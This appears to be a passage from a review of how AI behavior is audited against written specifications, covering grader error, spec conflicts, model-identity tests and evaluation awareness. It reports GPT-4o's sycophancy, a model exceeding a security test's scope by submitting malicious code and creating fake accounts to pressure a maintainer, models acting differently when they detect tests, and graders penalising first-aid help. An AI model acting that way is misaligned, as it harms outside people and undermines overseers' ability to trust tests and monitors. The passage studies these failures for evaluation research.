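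Guo and Wolfe also wrote sample answers for each prompt, had people label them, and compared the labels with their graders' verdicts. They looked into every mismatch to see whether the note, the grader or the person was wrong. This probably improved the notes, but they don't report how often the verdicts and labels matched.

Even a good grader can greatly overestimate the rate of a rare violation. Suppose the refund shop replaces its five letters with a written rule, "make sure the customer agrees before you refund", and has a language model grade the transcripts. The grader catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of proper refunds. If the true violation rate is 1 percent, the grader flags 5.85 percent of refunds, and only about 15 percent of those flags are correct.

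The shop can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates:

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 1 percent.

But if the shop believes the false-flag rate is 4 percent when it is really 5, the same formula gives about 2.2 percent, more than double the true value. Measuring the false-flag rate to within one point takes nearly 2,000 hand-labeled proper refunds. For rare and serious violations, it is usually easier to have people read every flagged transcript, plus a sample of the rest to find violations the grader missed.

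### When the specification is at fault

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which two reasonable principles conflict. They started from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in conversations with Claude, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, for example, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve costs.

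Twelve models answered the requests. For each value in a pair, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it) and placed the models' answers on it. The disagreement score for a request is the larger of the two standard deviations across models, one for each value. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

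Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and graded the answers, and the majority verdict counted. A flagged answer is one that the majority called non-compliant or ambiguous:

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
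| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3 percent | 3.6 percent |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9 percent | 5.1 percent |

The last column is the most informative. If five models give very different answers and all are flagged, the document may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found this with some requests that could serve either research or harm. Helping broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions". But a unanimous failure doesn't prove that the document is faulty, because the five models come from the same company and may share a fault, and some requests may be hard.

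Answers that all pass a compliance check can also differ greatly in usefulness. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense. All five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, and all five passed, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

The graders often disagreed. Claude flagged 48.1 percent of 5,000 answers, o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini flagged 36.5 percent. Pairs of graders gave the same verdict 68 to 77 percent of the time, but graders who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.42.

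Most of these disagreements came from different readings of the rules. In one case that people could also disagree about, a user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 considered this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude considered the omission itself a failure of accuracy.

The results depend heavily on the voting rule. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, graders flagged all five answers by majority vote in 9.7 percent of cases. When a flag from any one grader was enough, the figure was 49.4 percent. Anyone who quotes such a rate should also give the voting rule.

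Ahmed and colleagues describe another way a rule can fail. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also stick to disclaimers and generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the graders marked all of these answers as non-compliant, even though they were right given the rule's purpose. A developer who used these grades as a reward could train a model to withhold first-aid instructions.

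### Why the earlier measures don't carry over

Token replay needs a Petri net, an alignment needs a set of permitted runs, and bisimulation needs states that two systems can match step by step. A written behavior specification provides none of these. An evaluator could use the whole conversation as the state, as recursive semantic divergence does, but would still need to know what the reference model does next. The specification permits a huge range of replies without listing them or specifying how often each should occur.

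When a rule is ambiguous, the distance between it and the observed behavior also has no single value. Suppose that in 25 of the refund agent's 40 unconfirmed refunds, the customer's first message had named the order and asked for the money back. If that counts as agreement, the agent broke the written rule in 15 of 810 refunds, or 1.9 percent. If it doesn't, the rate is 4.9 percent. More data would narrow the margin of error around each rate but wouldn't help choose between them. Until the shop clarifies the rule, a report should give the result as a range from 1.9 to 4.9 percent.

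Conflicting rules are worse because, if no reply satisfies both, there is no permitted reply from which to measure a distance. The document then needs an order of priority. OpenAI's document ranks instructions by source, but this doesn't settle conflicts between two of OpenAI's own principles at the same level.

Chan also warns that if the public expects high adherence scores, developers may make rules vaguer or leave out the ones their models are likely to break. Scores would then rise without any change in behavior, so an auditor who compares scores over time should also compare the versions of the specification.

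The rate of a clearly defined event does carry over. For example, an evaluator can estimate how often a system tells a user that a product is safe when the developer's instructions say otherwise, attach a margin of error, and compare the rate between two systems, all without a formal model of the whole conversation.

### Is the service running the right model?

A customer who pays to use a model through an API (an interface for other software) can't see what runs on the provider's computers. Ahmed and colleagues cite audits showing that providers may serve quantized models without saying so. Quantized models store their parameters with fewer digits, which makes them cheaper to run but can change their answers.

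*Model Equality Testing* (2024) frames the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings, and tests whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Long answers, like long traces, hardly ever repeat, so the method doesn't count complete answers. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on how similar the answers are:

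MMD² = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

One version measures similarity by counting the positions where two answers match. For one-word answers, the similarity is 1 if the words are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent, while the API answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. Then MMD² is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02, compared with 0 for identical distributions.

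The difference measured from a sample will rarely be exactly 0, even if the models are identical. A standard remedy is to shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the difference each time. If few of the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones, the auditor concludes that the API is serving something other than the reference model.

A later method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, needs only one answer from the API for each prompt. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor also generates about 100 answers with the trusted copy and ranks the API's answer among them using that copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many ranks near one end of the scale indicate a different model.

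Both tests compare distributions. *DiFR* instead uses a shared random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices a model makes while writing. With the same seed, the same model should produce almost the same words, so a single answer provides much more evidence. But the auditor has to know the seed the provider used.

All these tests need a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download one for an open-weight model, but not for a closed model such as GPT or Claude. An outside auditor of a closed model can only compare its current answers with earlier ones, which may show that something changed but not whether the change was intended. A service can also pass an identity test while its model violates the written specification.

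### Two service failures in 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. This behavior violated the Model Spec, which already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Users quickly noticed and posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI said in May that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A trial that measures whether users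 like the answers is a poor way to detect sycophancy, since people often enjoy flattery.

The reference therefore contained the right rule, but no test covered it. Chan describes this as a general problem, because it is often unclear whether a rule in a specification has an evaluation. A table listing each rule and its tests would at least have shown that the sycophancy rule had none.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported a different kind of failure, in which three overlapping infrastructure faults had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler bug that could make the software miss the most probable next word.

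Users' complaints were again the main warning. Anthropic said its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

An identity test is the right kind of test for this failure because the intended model was running incorrectly, but the fault would have been hard to detect at first. The routing fault initially affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests and peaked at about 16 percent in one hour on August 31. If a fault affects a share f of requests, MMD² shrinks by a factor of f², so the auditor needs roughly 1/f² times as many samples as for a fault that affects every request. That is about 40 times as many at 16 percent and almost 16,000 times as many at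 0.8 percent.

A narrow check can be far more sensitive. A program that looks for Thai characters in answers to English questions can detect the fault from a single example, but only if someone has thought of that fault in advance. Misrouted users tended to stay on the wrong server for follow-up messages, so an auditor should use many separate sessions. A hundred messages in one session may all reach the same server.

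The identity test would not have caught the sycophancy. The service would have matched the updated model's files, since it was running exactly what OpenAI meant to run. A comparison with the previous month's answers would have shown a change, but a new version is supposed to answer differently.

A service can also go wrong when only its hidden instructions change. Chan gives the example of Grok, xAI's assistant, which frequently made antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorized change to its system prompt. Chan suggests that developers could use signed records from the hardware to prove that a service is using its published instructions.

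### When a model recognizes a test

Most conformance evidence about language models comes from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes one. A July 2026 incident shows how much this can complicate the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

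For Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the next step was to find out whether this was a one-off. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
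| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |

The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5. But the possibility of an alignment test also came up far more often in their written reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it came up in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

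A test can understate how often a model breaks a rule if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of test runs, but recognizes the test in 80 percent of runs and never breaks the rule in those. Its violation rate in the other 20 percent is then 5 percent. If real use resembles those runs, the test has understated the violation rate by a factor of five. If the model recognizes every test, the results contain no information about how it behaves when it believes it isn't being tested.

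Suspicion can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid in the real world. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent figure is hard to interpret. The share was 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 percent for the other models. But Mythos 5 was wrong about the maintainer in July, who was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

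Asking a model about the rules cannot replace observing its behavior on tasks. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary of the July run and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real. When asked directly, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample. Even with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. A model can therefore judge conduct correctly and still behave badly. Three-way consistency could detect this gap, but only if the test prompts include long and difficult tasks.

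Models appear to be recognizing tests more often. Anthropic reports significantly more verbalized awareness of evaluation in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped some choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

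As cheema points out, these figures don't measure whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair because an auditor needs the size of the effect to correct a violation rate. Under Claude's constitution, the model should also behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so a large effect would itself be a departure from the reference. Developers could estimate the effect by running the same tasks with the signs of a test removed, or by suppressing the internal signal for test awareness.

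### Formal checks on live agents

Logs from real use avoid much of this problem, but little of the evidence described so far comes from them. The studies of agents on prescribed workflows used test requests, benchmark tasks or a workshop, and none replayed a live service's log against a formal model. Chan lists evaluation results, incident reports and people's own experience with models as the existing evidence of behavior, and asks developers to also publish regular results on adherence after deployment. The two failures of 2025 are useful field evidence, but they came to light through complaints, and faults that users can't easily notice, such as subtle manipulation, may never prompt any.

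Some parts of a written specification are precise enough to check formally. Chan notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming agent, discusses how to avoid destroying data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the agent pauses for approval when it should. A rule that no destructive command may run without prior approval has the same form as the refund agent's confirmation rule. A program could check every logged session against it if the log records approvals and the developer has defined which commands are destructive.

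The same approach would suit the limits of a security test. If the operator lists the machines and accounts the agent may touch, the first action against anything else is a violation, however the agent explains it. This is an important advantage over a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable.
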